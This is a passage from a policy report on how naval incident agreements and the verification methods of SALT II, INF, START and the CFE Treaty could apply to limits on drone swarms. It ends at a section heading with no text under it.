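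The definition of an incident affects later totals even more. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book on the subject, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents between US forces and Soviet, Russian or Chinese forces since 1972. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts about 2,900 between NATO and Russia from 2013 to 2020 alone. In about 85% of those, one aircraft intercepted another, which does not necessarily break any rule.

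Even if the drop from 100 to 40 is reliable, the agreement may not have caused it. The National Defense University identifies three main reasons the two countries reached an agreement: fear that an incident could escalate, increasingly similar surveillance operations, and détente. Fear of escalation and détente could have made captains more careful without any agreement. The number of incidents also followed the political climate afterwards. It stayed low until 1977, rose to a peak in the late 1970s as relations worsened, and fell steadily from 1986. The rules barely changed in those years, so politics probably explains much of the variation.

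Some evidence also favours the agreement. The two navies met far more often after 1972. If encounters had doubled while incidents fell from 100 to 40, the number of incidents per encounter would have fallen by 80%. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 100 Soviet ships operated close to US forces in the Mediterranean, with few serious incidents.

The best evidence comes from a period when relations were very bad. In September 1983, the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. In the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016), the US Pacific Fleet's commander at the time recalls telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything, they should "cut it out", and says that they did.

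But in November 1983, a Soviet frigate collided with a US destroyer in the Arabian Sea after reportedly disrupting flights from a carrier. Early the next year, a Soviet carrier fired flares at an American frigate, hitting the ship and narrowly missing its captain. Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, concludes from US records of the negotiations that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the underlying tension. The agreement could still have made encounters safer, which is all its rules could be expected to do.

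### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

In February 1988, two American warships, the Yorktown and the Caron, sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of innocent passage, meaning peaceful transit through another state's coastal waters. Two Soviet warships deliberately bumped them, although the two navies had designed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to prevent such contact.

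One reason is that the agreement applied only on the high seas. Weeks counts submerged submarines and disputes over territorial waters as the main sources of serious incidents that it did not cover. Wider coverage might not have helped, however, because both governments had ordered their ships to act as they did, and the rules were much less able to restrain a captain who was following orders than one who was reckless.

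Griffiths nevertheless regards the episode as a success for the agreement. The captains could talk to one another during the incident, and little damage resulted. Four months later, admirals from both sides discussed the collisions frankly at the yearly meeting and made recommendations to their governments. In September 1989, the Soviet Union formally recognized the right of innocent passage for warships, and the United States said it would no longer need to challenge Soviet claims in that area. The agreement therefore helped the two governments settle the dispute behind the collisions, though it had not prevented them.

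### The 2014 rules for the Pacific

By the end of 1991, the Soviet Union had similar agreements with nine other Western countries. The 1972 agreement outlasted the Cold War. US and Russian delegations held their yearly meeting in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018), and the U.S. Naval Institute described the agreement as still in place in 2023.

The United States and China took a looser approach. In 1998, they agreed to hold regular consultations on maritime safety, but Griffiths finds no sign that these helped in 2001, when a Chinese fighter and a US surveillance plane collided and the Chinese pilot died. In 2009, three Chinese government ships and two cargo ships obstructed the Impeccable, a US surveillance ship. According to Pedrozo, the cargo ships tried to snag the cable the Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship and forced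 it to make an emergency stop.

Pedrozo argues that a copy of the 1972 agreement would not have covered most such cases, because civilian agencies and private vessels carried out most of the harassment. The United States and China also disagree about what foreign military ships may do within 200 nautical miles of China's coast, so an action that an American captain considers harassment may be law enforcement to a Chinese captain.

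In April 2014, naval chiefs meeting in Qingdao adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. A Chinese naval ship had nearly collided with a US cruiser the year before, according to Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014). All 21 member states of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium voted for the Code (Zhou, *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*, 2014). The Code includes a basic communications plan. Under its guidelines, naval ships and aircraft should keep a safe speed and distance, stay away from formations, and avoid aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars at one another.

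The Code is not legally binding, and the area it covers is unclear. It also applies only to naval ships and aircraft, although most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft, as *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out.

Later in 2014, the United States and China signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for encounters between their forces. It is voluntary and provides for a yearly assessment of the previous year's incidents. In September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the US destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. Both navies had accepted the Code and the memorandum, so the gap in coverage for civilian vessels cannot explain this incident. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* suggested that the incident might persuade the two governments to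 replace their "ambiguous and voluntary" understandings with a binding agreement.

The meetings have also been easier to disrupt than the Cold War ones. China suspended the maritime safety talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In 1985, the US defense secretary cancelled that year's meeting with the Soviet Navy after Soviet forces killed an American officer in East Germany, but the two navies still met before the end of the year.

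### Applying the rules to swarms

All these arrangements rely on a ship or aircraft having a commander on board. The other side can identify the ship and signal to its commander, whose own navy can punish misconduct. Griffiths notes that international law and custom expect "qualified and disciplined individuals" to control naval forces. The table shows how each main provision is affected when nobody is on board, and when a hundred uncrewed vehicles arrive together.

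| Provision | Nobody on board | A hundred vehicles together |
|---|---|---|
| Stay well clear | Works if the rule sets a distance that software can follow | Each vehicle can keep its distance while the group surrounds a ship |
| No simulated attacks | Hard to apply when the vehicle is itself the weapon | The crew has no time to judge each approach |
| Signals | Need a remote operator or a code that software can read | A reply from one vehicle may not commit the others |
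| Advance notice | Works as before | Works as before, and can include the number of vehicles |
| Reports through attachés | Work if the crew can identify the owner | The crew may not know which vehicle caused the danger |
| Yearly meetings | Work as before | Work as before, but need records of what the vehicles did |

The fixed distances that the Americans rejected in 1972 would suit drones better than the wording that replaced them. "Well clear" calls for a seaman's judgment, but a drone's program has to use a number, like the radius at which the repulsion rule in the 100-drone experiment took effect. However, a distance rule written for single vehicles would not prevent a blockade. If 100 uncrewed boats formed a ring around a warship at a distance of one kilometre, each would comply with a 500-metre limit, but the boats would be only 63 metres apart. Unless they moved aside, the warship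 would have to pass within about 30 metres of at least one of them to leave.

The ban on simulated attacks depends on a visible difference between steering a ship and aiming its weapons. For a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, steering and aiming are the same act. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in 72 seconds. If a hundred drones approached a ship together from that distance at that speed, its crew would have less than a second to assess each one and would probably have to treat the whole group as either harmless or hostile.

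A swarm would also be harder to turn back by signal than a ship. A Soviet captain who acknowledged a signal could turn the whole ship. An operator ashore could answer a radio call on behalf of a swarm, provided that jamming had not cut the link, but the order to turn back would then have to reach every vehicle. If each vehicle in a swarm of 100 had a 99% chance of receiving and obeying the order, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would turn back would be only about 37%.

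The provisions that people carry out on land apply best to drone swarms. Staff officers can announce a swarm exercise three days ahead as easily as a missile test, and admirals can discuss drones at a yearly meeting. Complaints would be harder to prove, because a small drone may carry no visible flag or number. The incentive to settle them might also be weaker. Weeks puts the navies' wish to avoid losing lives and expensive ships first among the reasons the 1972 agreement succeeded, but a collision may cost the owner of a cheap drone very little. When a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone in 2023, no American pilot was at risk, though a crewed ship near a drone collision would still be in danger.

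None of the provisions directly limits scale, autonomy or self-organization. Rules of this kind could limit scale locally, for example by banning either side from sending more than 20 uncrewed vehicles within five kilometres of a foreign warship. The warship's crew could check compliance with radar and cameras, if these could distinguish individual vehicles, without knowing how many more the other side had in storage. No similar rule is available for autonomy or self-organization, because the crew could not observe either directly.

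Responsibility would pass from the captain to the officer who launched the swarm and the engineers who wrote its software. This could be an advantage, because a software change can correct every drone of the same type, while reprimanding a captain corrects only one ship. But the navy that complained would have no way to see the change, and would have to wait for the next encounter to find out whether it had worked.

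## How SALT, INF and START counted hidden warheads

By the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles that could drop several warheads on separate targets. Satellites could count the silos, but a silo looked the same from above whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. Drones pose a similar problem because their software can't be seen from outside. Nuclear negotiators first relied on test flights to infer how many warheads a missile carried, and later on inspectors.

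### The type rule in SALT II

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. At most 1,200 of these could be launchers for missiles with several independently targetable warheads, and at most 820 of those could be on land.

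The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each side relied on its national technical means, which included satellites that photographed silos, shipyards and airfields, radars that tracked test flights, and receivers that picked up telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits to its engineers during a test. Both governments promised not to interfere with these systems, deliberately conceal weapons, or build shelters that blocked the view of silos. They could encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification. This rule left room for dispute because the side encrypting the telemetry would decide which measurements the other side needed.

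Test flights gave the negotiators something to count. Their rule worked in three steps:

1. If any missile of a type had flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, the whole type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if other tests had used only one.
2. If a launcher had ever contained or fired such a missile, it counted as a multiple-warhead launcher.
3. All launchers of the same type then counted too, apart from those used for tests and training, whatever was inside them.

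This is a type rule, which treats every weapon of a type as having the greatest capability shown by any one of them. Observers therefore had to identify types and count launchers, but never had to look inside a missile.

SALT II also barred both sides from putting more warheads on existing land-based missiles than the largest number already tested, which was ten for the Soviet RS-20 and seven for the American Minuteman III. A missile could practise a release by turning to a new aim point without releasing a warhead, so the treaty counted every such manoeuvre as a warhead. The United States had deployed the Minuteman III with no more than three warheads and promised to keep to three in tests and in service. Soviet radars could check the tests, but the Soviet Union had to trust the United States about the number on missiles in their silos.

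### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule was hard to apply at two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1976), Fred Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the fields together had 180 launchers, all of the type that American analysts associated with the SS-19, a multiple-warhead missile. Intelligence indicated that some launchers held the older SS-11 instead, but there was no hard evidence of how many held each missile. Soviet negotiators said that most of the missiles did not have multiple warheads.

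President Carter wanted all 180 launchers in the two fields to count towards the limit of 820. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the issue "artificially contrived" at the White House in September 1977 and insisted that American satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart by their visible features. He then agreed to count them all, and described the decision as painful.

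If the Soviet account of the mix was accurate, Moscow had agreed to count more than 90 SS-11s as multiple-warhead SS-19s. The 180 launchers took up 22% of its allowance for land-based multiple-warhead missiles. In return, neither government had to prove what was in the silos. But the concession also removed a reason for restraint, because the Soviet Union gained nothing under the treaty by keeping an SS-11 in a silo that counted as holding an SS-19.

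Carter also warned at the same meeting that a state could test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with multiple warheads already proved on another missile. Gromyko doubted that American instruments might miss something during a test and asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" But Carter was concerned about changes made after the test, when there would be nothing to observe.

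### Visible differences on bombers and pilotless aircraft

A type rule can also count aircraft that are not used as bombers. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a heavy bomber type, as refuelling tankers. To keep them out of the count, SALT II required the Soviet Union to give them "functionally related observable differences", which are features visible to a satellite that show the aircraft cannot do a bomber's job. Removing the bomb-bay doors and sealing the opening would qualify, but painting the tail a different colour would not, because it does not affect what the aircraft can do.

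The treaty was less strict about existing heavy bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles. They only had to differ externally from those that did, even if the difference had no effect on what they could carry. A state could remove or copy such a difference fairly cheaply.

SALT II applied a type rule to pilotless aircraft in its definition of air-launched cruise missiles. If one vehicle of a type had carried a weapon in a flight test or in service, all vehicles of that type counted as weapon carriers. Unarmed pilotless aircraft fell outside the definition if they looked different from cruise missiles, and the treaty barred both sides from converting them into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The negotiators therefore faced the problem of a drone that might be either a scout or a weapon.

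The treaty never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to delay its consideration on 3 January 1980, days after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. President Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organization, lists the Soviet SS-25 missile among his reasons. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. Washington considered the SS-25 a second, but Moscow maintained that it was a modernized version of an old one. The treaty's definition of a new type was meant to prevent such disputes. It covered any missile that differed from existing ones by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or payload, or that had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. However, the two sides disagreed about the SS-25's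 measurements.

### Telling the SS-20 from the SS-25

The SS-25 caused a different problem for the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the three-warhead SS-20 but not the single-warhead SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres. Both missiles travelled on trucks inside sealed canisters, and the Soviet Union planned to base SS-25s at some former SS-20 sites. American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

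The solution was to count neutrons, which nuclear warheads give off and which pass through a canister wall. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a chapter of the official history of the American inspection agency, describes the procedure:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team took readings outside the canisters at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks.
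2. At a converted base, inspectors measured each canister from the outside and compared the result with the benchmark.
3. If the two differed by no more than 50%, the missile counted as permitted. If they differed by more, the Soviet side had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings showed, the inspectors could then choose one canister at random and have it opened.

The 50% margin was generous but probably sufficient, because three warheads that gave off neutrons at the same rate would produce a reading 200% above that of one. The test also protected secrets fairly well, since a neutron count reveals much less about a warhead than taking it apart. The random opening guarded against shielding or other ways of fooling the detector.

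Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this case with AI. The detectors measured a physical quantity that experts on both sides could confirm, but no comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will behave harmfully. A physical measurement of this kind also would not distinguish two identical drones running different programs.

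### Inspections and the factory gate at Votkinsk

The neutron measurements were a small part of a large inspection effort. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, counts 129 American and 31 Soviet inspections in July and August 1988 alone, to check each side's declared numbers. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. Both used all 60 inspections allowed in the first three years. By the end of May 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

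Short notice mattered because missiles can move. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' warning of a visit but named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to bring the inspectors there. Up to six times a year, either side could also ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a chosen base for permitted mobile missiles. The host had six hours to open them and display the missiles or launchers in the open, where satellites could see them.

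None of this would have stopped the Soviet Union from building new SS-20s and shipping them out as SS-25s. The same factory, at Votkinsk in the Urals, had assembled both missiles. Their first stages were similar, and the missiles left the plant in similar railcars. The second stage helped to distinguish them, because it was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25.

The treaty therefore let American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its gate around the clock for up to 13 years. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another chapter of the official history. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. Every vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one gate, where inspectors could weigh and measure it and scan its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have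 a canister opened to look at the missile inside. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

Gate monitoring depended on the size of the missiles. A missile of that class needs a railcar, so inspectors could ignore anything too small to carry one. A small quadcopter fits in a rucksack, so inspectors at a drone factory would have to search every van and every worker. They would also need to find the factories, since a workshop with a few benches can assemble small drones. Gate monitoring would make more sense for the vehicles that launch them. Launchers like those of the Chinese Atlas system hold 48 drones each, so 208 of them would hold 9,984, just under the 10,000 in the scale clause. SALT II also banned equipment for reloading silos quickly and the storage of spare missiles beside them. A limit on drone launchers would need a similar rule, but a hidden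 stock of spare drones would be much harder to find than a hidden missile.

### Test data and warhead inspections under START

START, which the two governments signed on 31 July 1991, combined the type rule with inspections. Each type of missile had an agreed number of warheads, and every deployed missile of the type counted as carrying that many. To stop a state from keeping the number low by testing with only a few, START set a floor for most new multiple-warhead types. The floor depended on the weight that the missile could carry:

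minimum warheads counted = 40% of payload ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down

A missile with a payload of 2,100 kilograms and warheads of 100 kilograms each would count as having at least eight warheads, even if it had never flown with more than three, because the minimum was based on a judgment of what the missile could do.

START also went further than SALT II on test data. Each side had to broadcast its telemetry during flight tests, with encryption allowed only in limited cases, and then hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The other side could compare these recordings with the signals it had received itself. The data helped analysts estimate a missile's payload and count the manoeuvres it made to release warheads, so they could independently check the number of warheads agreed for its type.

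Each side could then carry out ten warhead inspections a year on missiles in service. The inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host exposed the missile's front section out of sight of satellites and passers-by. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, provided that the inspectors could still see that there were no more than the agreed number. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which settled such details, approved a kit for checking that certain objects were not nuclear. The kit had two helium-3 neutron detectors and a counting time of about 150 seconds.

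New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile instead of assuming that all missiles of a type carried the same number. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads, with every heavy bomber counting as one. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile, and they picked one missile to check. If a fifth of the missiles at every base carried more warheads than declared, a single random check would have a 20% chance of exposing this, and ten independent checks would have a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance. Ten visits a year were therefore enough to make large-scale cheating risky, though a state that overloaded only one missile in a hundred would probably have gone undetected.

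These inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and New START expired in February 2026. As of September 2026, there was "no successor in sight", according to Wan, Tefera and colleagues in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. Both countries can still photograph each other's silos, but they have lost the right to look under a nose cone, and the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites and concealing missiles has lapsed.

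Wan and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues argue that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Richter finds that trust grew during the INF inspections of 1988, as the teams confirmed the declared figures and got to know their counterparts. This suggests that some of the trust can develop after inspections begin. But two governments first had to agree to admit the teams, and a drone agreement would face the same obstacle.

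### A type rule for drones

A drone version of the rule could count every drone of a model as a swarm weapon once any drone of that model has flown, in a test or in combat, in a group that divided targets or roles among its members. The rule would apply whether or not the drones carried explosives, just as it applies to a missile that only simulates a release.

Suppose a state is limited to 10,000 armed drones that can operate in a swarm, and it owns three models.

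| Model | Number owned | What foreign observers have seen | Number counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kite, an attack drone | 4,000 | In a test with 30, one was shot down and another took over its target | 4,000 |
| Lark, an attack drone | 5,000 | Each flies alone with its own pilot | 0 |
| Tern, a scout | 3,000 | Groups divide up search areas; one Tern dropped a grenade in combat | 3,000 |

The state's total is 7,000. All 4,000 Kites count, though perhaps only 500 have the swarm software, just as all 180 launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk counted. The Terns count because one has carried a weapon, the same rule SALT II applied to pilotless aircraft. If the state then tests a dozen Larks in a self-organizing group and a foreign observer notices, its total rises to 12,000 and it must scrap 2,000 drones.

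A single test therefore adds many drones to the state's count, which might discourage the state from developing a swarm of Larks at all. The rule also requires no access to software. But it gives the state no reason to limit the software to 500 Kites, since the other 3,500 already count.

Visible differences could exempt some models. A drone piloted through a fibre-optic cable carries a bulky spool, and without a radio it cannot send messages directly to its neighbours. This comes close to the kind of functional difference that SALT II required of the Soviet tankers. An inspector would have to open a sample of the drones to confirm that they contained no radio, and the pilots' computers could still coordinate the group from the ground.

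A type rule works much less well for the autonomy clause. An observer might see a drone turn to take over a lost drone's target, but would seldom have grounds to say that a model had attacked without human approval.

### Where the drone rule breaks down

The most serious weakness is the one Carter described in 1977. The state could perfect its swarm software on Kites, which already count as swarm weapons, and copy it to the Larks when it wanted to use them. Putting multiple warheads on a missile takes warheads, specialized equipment and a crew at each silo. By contrast, if loading software takes ten minutes per drone, 100 technicians could convert all 5,000 Larks in a little over eight hours. The software might need adjusting for a different airframe, but the state could prepare for that in advance. The number of swarm weapons could therefore rise overnight from the 7,000 counted under the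 rule to 12,000.

A state could also hide much of its swarm testing. Long-range missiles have to fly thousands of kilometres, and SALT II listed the test ranges from which each side launched them. Swarm engineers, by contrast, can develop a swarm's rules in computer simulations, as they did for most of the task-sharing methods described earlier, and then fly a few small drones inside a hangar. Simulations may miss faults like the one Swarmer had early on, when its drones overloaded their own network with messages. A cautious commander would want to see a large swarm fly outdoors before relying on it, so some tests would probably remain visible. But there might be few of them, and a state at war could learn the rest in combat.

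Third, the rule would count too many drones. Any drone with a radio and a capable enough processor can, in principle, run an auction for targets. If the threshold were exchanging data to avoid collisions, the rule would cover delivery drones and farm sprayers once someone armed one of them. A higher threshold, such as taking over another drone's target, would help for a while. But armed forces also buy commercial models in large numbers, and a single test by one army could make every drone of a popular model count as a swarm weapon. SALT II did not have this problem because the superpowers did not buy their missiles from a common supplier.

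Negotiators might respond to hidden testing by following START's floor for new missiles and counting hardware by its capability, regardless of its test record. But for drones, this would make the overcounting worse. A state with 60,000 networked attack drones would hardly accept a limit of 10,000 on all of them, and a limit of 60,000 would restrain very little.

Even the definition of "model" can be abused. Under a 5% test like the one in SALT II, a two-kilogram Kite with a battery 120 grams heavier would be a new type with no test history. Drone makers change parts far more often than missile designers did, so disputes like the one over the SS-25 could arise every few months. A better definition would group all drones that can run the same software, but it would cover many more models and require a way to check the software.

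### Sharing data from swarm tests

Exchanging test data, as the two sides did under START, would address part of the problem. Before an outdoor test, a state would announce the model and number of drones. Afterwards it would hand over a log of each drone's position, each target assigned, the time of every loss, and any change of assignment that followed. The log for the 30 Kites would show whether the drone that took over the lost drone's target did so through messages with its neighbours or on an order from the ground. Foreign radar could not establish this, and it would determine whether 4,000 drones counted.

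The other side would need a way to check that the log was genuine, since the state running the test could falsify it. Missile telemetry travelled far enough for foreign ships and ground stations to record it themselves. Small drones transmit to one another over short distances, so the inspecting state would need receivers on the test range, or at least a radar there to compare the drones' actual paths with those in the log.

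Secrecy would also limit the exchange. A complete record of the messages would reveal much the same weaknesses as the code, along with the frequencies to jam. Leaving out the messages' contents and rounding the times to the nearest few seconds would hide some of this, but it would also make a false log easier to write. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could regulate autonomous behaviours that can be observed from outside, and a log of only visible events would fit that approach. But the log would cover only declared flights, and the Larks would not appear in it until they had flown as a swarm.

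## How the CFE Treaty counted tanks and aircraft across Europe

SALT and START covered a few thousand missiles and bombers. A limit on armed drones would cover far more weapons, spread over many more bases. The closest precedent is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed on 19 November 1990. It capped tanks, guns and aircraft between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and inspectors checked the totals by visiting bases and counting. One of its aims was to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack, which is also the main reason for capping drones.

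### Five categories of weapon

The treaty set a ceiling for each alliance in five categories, and a lower one for any single state.

| | Each alliance | Any single state |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The negotiators defined most of these weapons by features an inspector could see or measure. In the treaty text published by FAS, an American research organization, a tracked vehicle counts as a tank if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and has a fully rotating gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre. Artillery must have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres.

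Some vehicles shared a chassis with a troop carrier and looked like one from the outside, but had no room for an infantry squad because they carried radios or other equipment. The treaty called these "look-alikes" and left them out of the ceilings. States still had to declare them, and inspectors could have the doors and hatches opened to check that a squad would not fit.

Each alliance could keep no more than 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks with active units. The rest had to stay in fenced depots with no more than three gates. Except for a few vehicles needing maintenance, a state had to give 42 days' notice before taking anything out, so the other side would have warning of a build-up from storage.

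### Inspections and the chance of catching a cheat

Every year, each state declared how many weapons it had and where they were. Inspectors then checked a sample of the declared units and depots. FAS's *Protocol on Inspection* sets out the procedure:

1. The inspecting state gave at least 36 hours' notice of its team's arrival, without naming the site.
2. Between one and 16 hours after landing, the team named a site. The host normally had nine hours to get the team there, and could not refuse.
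3. The host provided a map of the site and explained any difference between the number of weapons declared and the number present.
4. Up to nine inspectors then had 48 hours to look around and count. They could bring binoculars, cameras, tape measures and flashlights.

After the initial reductions, each state had to accept inspections of 15% of its declared units and depots each year. Up to 23% of these could instead be challenge inspections, in which inspectors chose an area of up to 65 square kilometres that did not have to contain a declared site.

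A sample of 15% can deter cheating because a state does not know which sites the inspectors will choose. The calculation is the same as for the New START missile checks. If a share f of the sites violates the treaty and inspectors visit n sites at random, then

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A state with 133 declared sites would receive about 20 inspections a year. If 5% of the sites held too many weapons, the inspectors would have a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first year and an 87% chance within two years. Reaching a 95% chance in one year would take 59 inspections.

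The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize a violation when they visit. If they noticed only half of the violations, their chance of finding one in the first year would fall to 40%. But satellite images can help a team choose sites better than at random.

For tanks, 64% may be enough. If each violating site hid ten extra tanks, the state would gain about 70, which would matter little against a national ceiling of up to 13,300. Inspectors could miss a violation that small and still meet Nitze's standard.

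### What the treaty achieved

States had 40 months to meet their ceilings. They had to complete at least a quarter of the reductions within 16 months and at least 60% within 28. They could destroy the surplus weapons or turn some types into museum pieces, practice targets or civilian vehicles. Inspectors had a right to watch the work at declared sites.

*Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2008), a US government fact sheet, credits the treaty and related commitments with eliminating more than 69,000 weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* lists more than 52,000 reductions under the treaty from 1992 to 2008 and nearly 18,000 voluntary reductions below the limits. Together these come to about 70,000, so the fact sheet's total may include the voluntary reductions. States had carried out some 6,000 inspections by the end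 of 2008.

Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved large amounts of equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. It also reassigned some to naval and coastal defence units, arguing that the treaty did not cover their equipment. Both moves exploited the treaty's boundaries, but satellites could still see the equipment. American Diplomacy's *CFE Will It Remain a Cornerstone of European Security* (2007) describes this as an ominous beginning, but the treaty survived the dispute. In 1995, Belarus interrupted its reductions, saying it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them, and resumed only after Germany offered help.

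The treaty eventually broke down over politics. In 1999, its members agreed on a new version that replaced the limits on the two alliances with limits on each country, since the Warsaw Pact no longer existed. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia objected that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO without being subject to any limits, and in December 2007 it stopped exchanging data and accepting inspections. The United States stopped sharing data with Russia in 2011. Russia left the treaty on 7 November 2023, and NATO members announced the same day that they would suspend their participation.

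Russia had broken the separate limits on its northern and southern flanks, but its overall total stayed within the treaty's limit. In January 2007, it reported 23,266 weapons against a limit of 28,216, and NATO members held only 60% of the weapons they were allowed. The counting worked well enough for both sides to know this, but it did not keep them in the treaty.

### The Vienna Document on military exercises

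A second agreement from 1990, the Vienna Document, deals mainly with what armies do. It applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which last updated it in 2011. Under its main threshold, described in *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a state must notify all the others at least 42 days before an exercise that involves 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. It must also invite observers if the exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.

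A well-known gap in the Document lets a state wait until an exercise begins to notify the others, if commanders ordered the exercise without warning their own troops. The Document also worked poorly in March 2014, when unidentified armed men repeatedly turned back a group of military representatives from OSCE states who were trying to enter Crimea at Ukraine's invitation. Shakirov quotes the analyst Johan Engvall, who called the Document a "fair-weather" tool, too weak for a severe crisis.

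Germany and 33 other states proposed an update to the Vienna Document in 2019, but Russia rejected it. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), Russia suspended its participation in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and permanently abandoned the Document that March, after invading Ukraine. Most other members still apply it.

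### Why counting small drones would fail

The scale clause's ceiling of 10,000 armed drones is half the number of tanks the CFE Treaty allowed each alliance. But states can produce drones far faster than tanks, so inspectors might not be able to check the drone ceiling the way they checked tanks.

In November 2025, US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Reuters that Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. Driscoll was arguing for a large purchase, and his figure for China is an estimate of capacity rather than output. But Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had also put Ukraine's capacity at four million in October 2024. Most of these drones are small and are flown by one pilot each, so they would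 count as swarm weapons only if their software were changed.

Even if Russia or Ukraine actually made only two million drones a year, either could build 10,000 in less than two days. Under CFE rules, up to 61 hours could pass between the notice of an inspection and the team's arrival at a base. In that time, a state making four million drones a year would produce about 28,000. An army that loses thousands of drones a day may also have a small stock at any moment but still be able to launch very large numbers.

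Small drones are also easy to hide. If a quadcopter in its box takes up 20 litres, 10,000 of them would fill about three 40-foot shipping containers. A state could keep them all at one base, and inspectors visiting 20 of 133 sites would have only a 15% chance of choosing it. If the state used a civilian warehouse instead, visits to declared sites would never find them. A country the size of Ukraine contains more than 9,000 areas of 65 square kilometres, and the CFE quotas would allow only four or five challenge inspections a year, so inspectors would need a tip-off about where to look.

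The CFE rules on access would make hiding drones even easier. The host could refuse to open any container with a dimension under two metres, or to admit inspectors to rooms that could be entered only through ordinary doors no more than two metres wide. These rules protected secrets and did little to weaken inspections, because a tank would not fit in such a container or through such a door. However, a crate measuring 1.9 by 2 by 2 metres could hold 380 boxed quadcopters. Inspectors looking for drones would need the right to open almost every box and cupboard on a base, including those that hold codes, radios and personal files.

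Finally, the treaty did not count weapons still being manufactured, which was reasonable for tanks because they take a long time to finish. But if a drone's final assembly takes an hour, 1,000 workers could turn 10,000 kits into drones in a ten-hour shift. Counting the kits would not solve the problem, because the same motors, batteries and cameras go into drones for farmers and film crews. The word "armed" in the scale clause creates a similar loophole, since adding a release mechanism and a grenade can turn a cargo drone into a bomber.

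### Launchers, carriers and large drones

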